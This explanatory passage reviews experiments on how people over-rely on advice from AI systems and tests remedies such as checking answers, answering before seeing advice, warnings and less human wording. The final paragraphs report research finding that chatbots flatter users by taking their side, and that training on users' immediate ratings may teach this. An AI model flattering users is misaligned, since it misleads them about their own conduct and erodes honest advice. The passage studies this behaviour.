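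Checking of this kind hardly reduces the use of good advice, since a correct answer usually passes the check. But it takes time, so people should save it for decisions where a mistake would be serious. An estimate of how much water to carry needs checking more than the date of a village festival does, because a wrong estimate can be fatal, while a wrong date only spoils a day's outing.

### Answering first

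People who commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's can at least notice when the two disagree. If they read the chatbot's answer first, they may never find out that they would have answered differently.

But people who notice a disagreement don't always resolve it well. In both the drone simulation and the population quiz, participants answered every question before seeing any advice, yet they still switched answers in 58% of disagreements in each experiment. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have reduced participants' reliance on it.

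Vicente and Matute tested a looser version of the idea in their third experiment. Half of the participants classified 40 samples on their own before they got any labels. The researchers expected this practice to protect them, but once the labels appeared, they misclassified 37% of the misleading samples, the same percentage as participants who had labels from the start. The practice group had done the task almost perfectly minutes earlier, so knowing how to do it was evidently not enough. Having them classify each sample before seeing its label might have worked better, because it would have forced them to look at the sample.

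Answering before seeing the chatbot's advice may also lead people to reject more good advice. A person who has committed to an answer may want to defend it, much as the Seattle drivers overruled perfectly accurate traffic reports. This would do the most harm with the most accurate chatbots, because most of the advice that people rejected would be right.

### Warnings and wording

A general warning that the AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it applies equally to every answer, so people who take it seriously will discount right and wrong answers alike. Often people don't seem to take it seriously. The robot in the drone simulation told participants that it was fallible, and they followed its random advice anyway. In the second tissue experiment, 58% of the people with labels reported noticing mistakes in the AI's advice, as did 81% of all participants in the third, yet many continued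 to rely on it.

Feedback on particular answers is more powerful, but students who received it in the navigation experiment began ignoring the GPS's correct directions as well as its wrong ones. If a chatbot is usually accurate, one memorable mistake could lead people to reject a lot of good advice, as happened with Dietvorst's forecasting model.

Teaching people how language models work seems to have a more limited effect. The video that presented the models as machines made people warier only of answers that contradicted themselves. As a result, they missed out on little good advice, but they were no warier of wrong answers that were consistent.

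Many researchers would also like chatbots to sound less human. Freire and colleagues suggest that even the verb in "ChatGPT says" encourages people to treat the program as a speaker with intentions. But changing the tone has had little effect on people's decisions. In their experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues wrote each response in two styles, one machine-like and the other with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". Whether the response took people's side affected how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The style affected neither, though it did affect how moral they thought the model was.

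A company could reduce that problem by training its chatbot to flatter less. But a chatbot that condemned everyone, like the critical one in the experiment, would give bad advice to people who had done nothing wrong. The company might also lose customers, since people said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers who train models on users' immediate ratings may be teaching them to flatter, because users rate flattering answers more highly. They suggest disclaimers and lessons about sycophancy to help users resist it, but did not test either.
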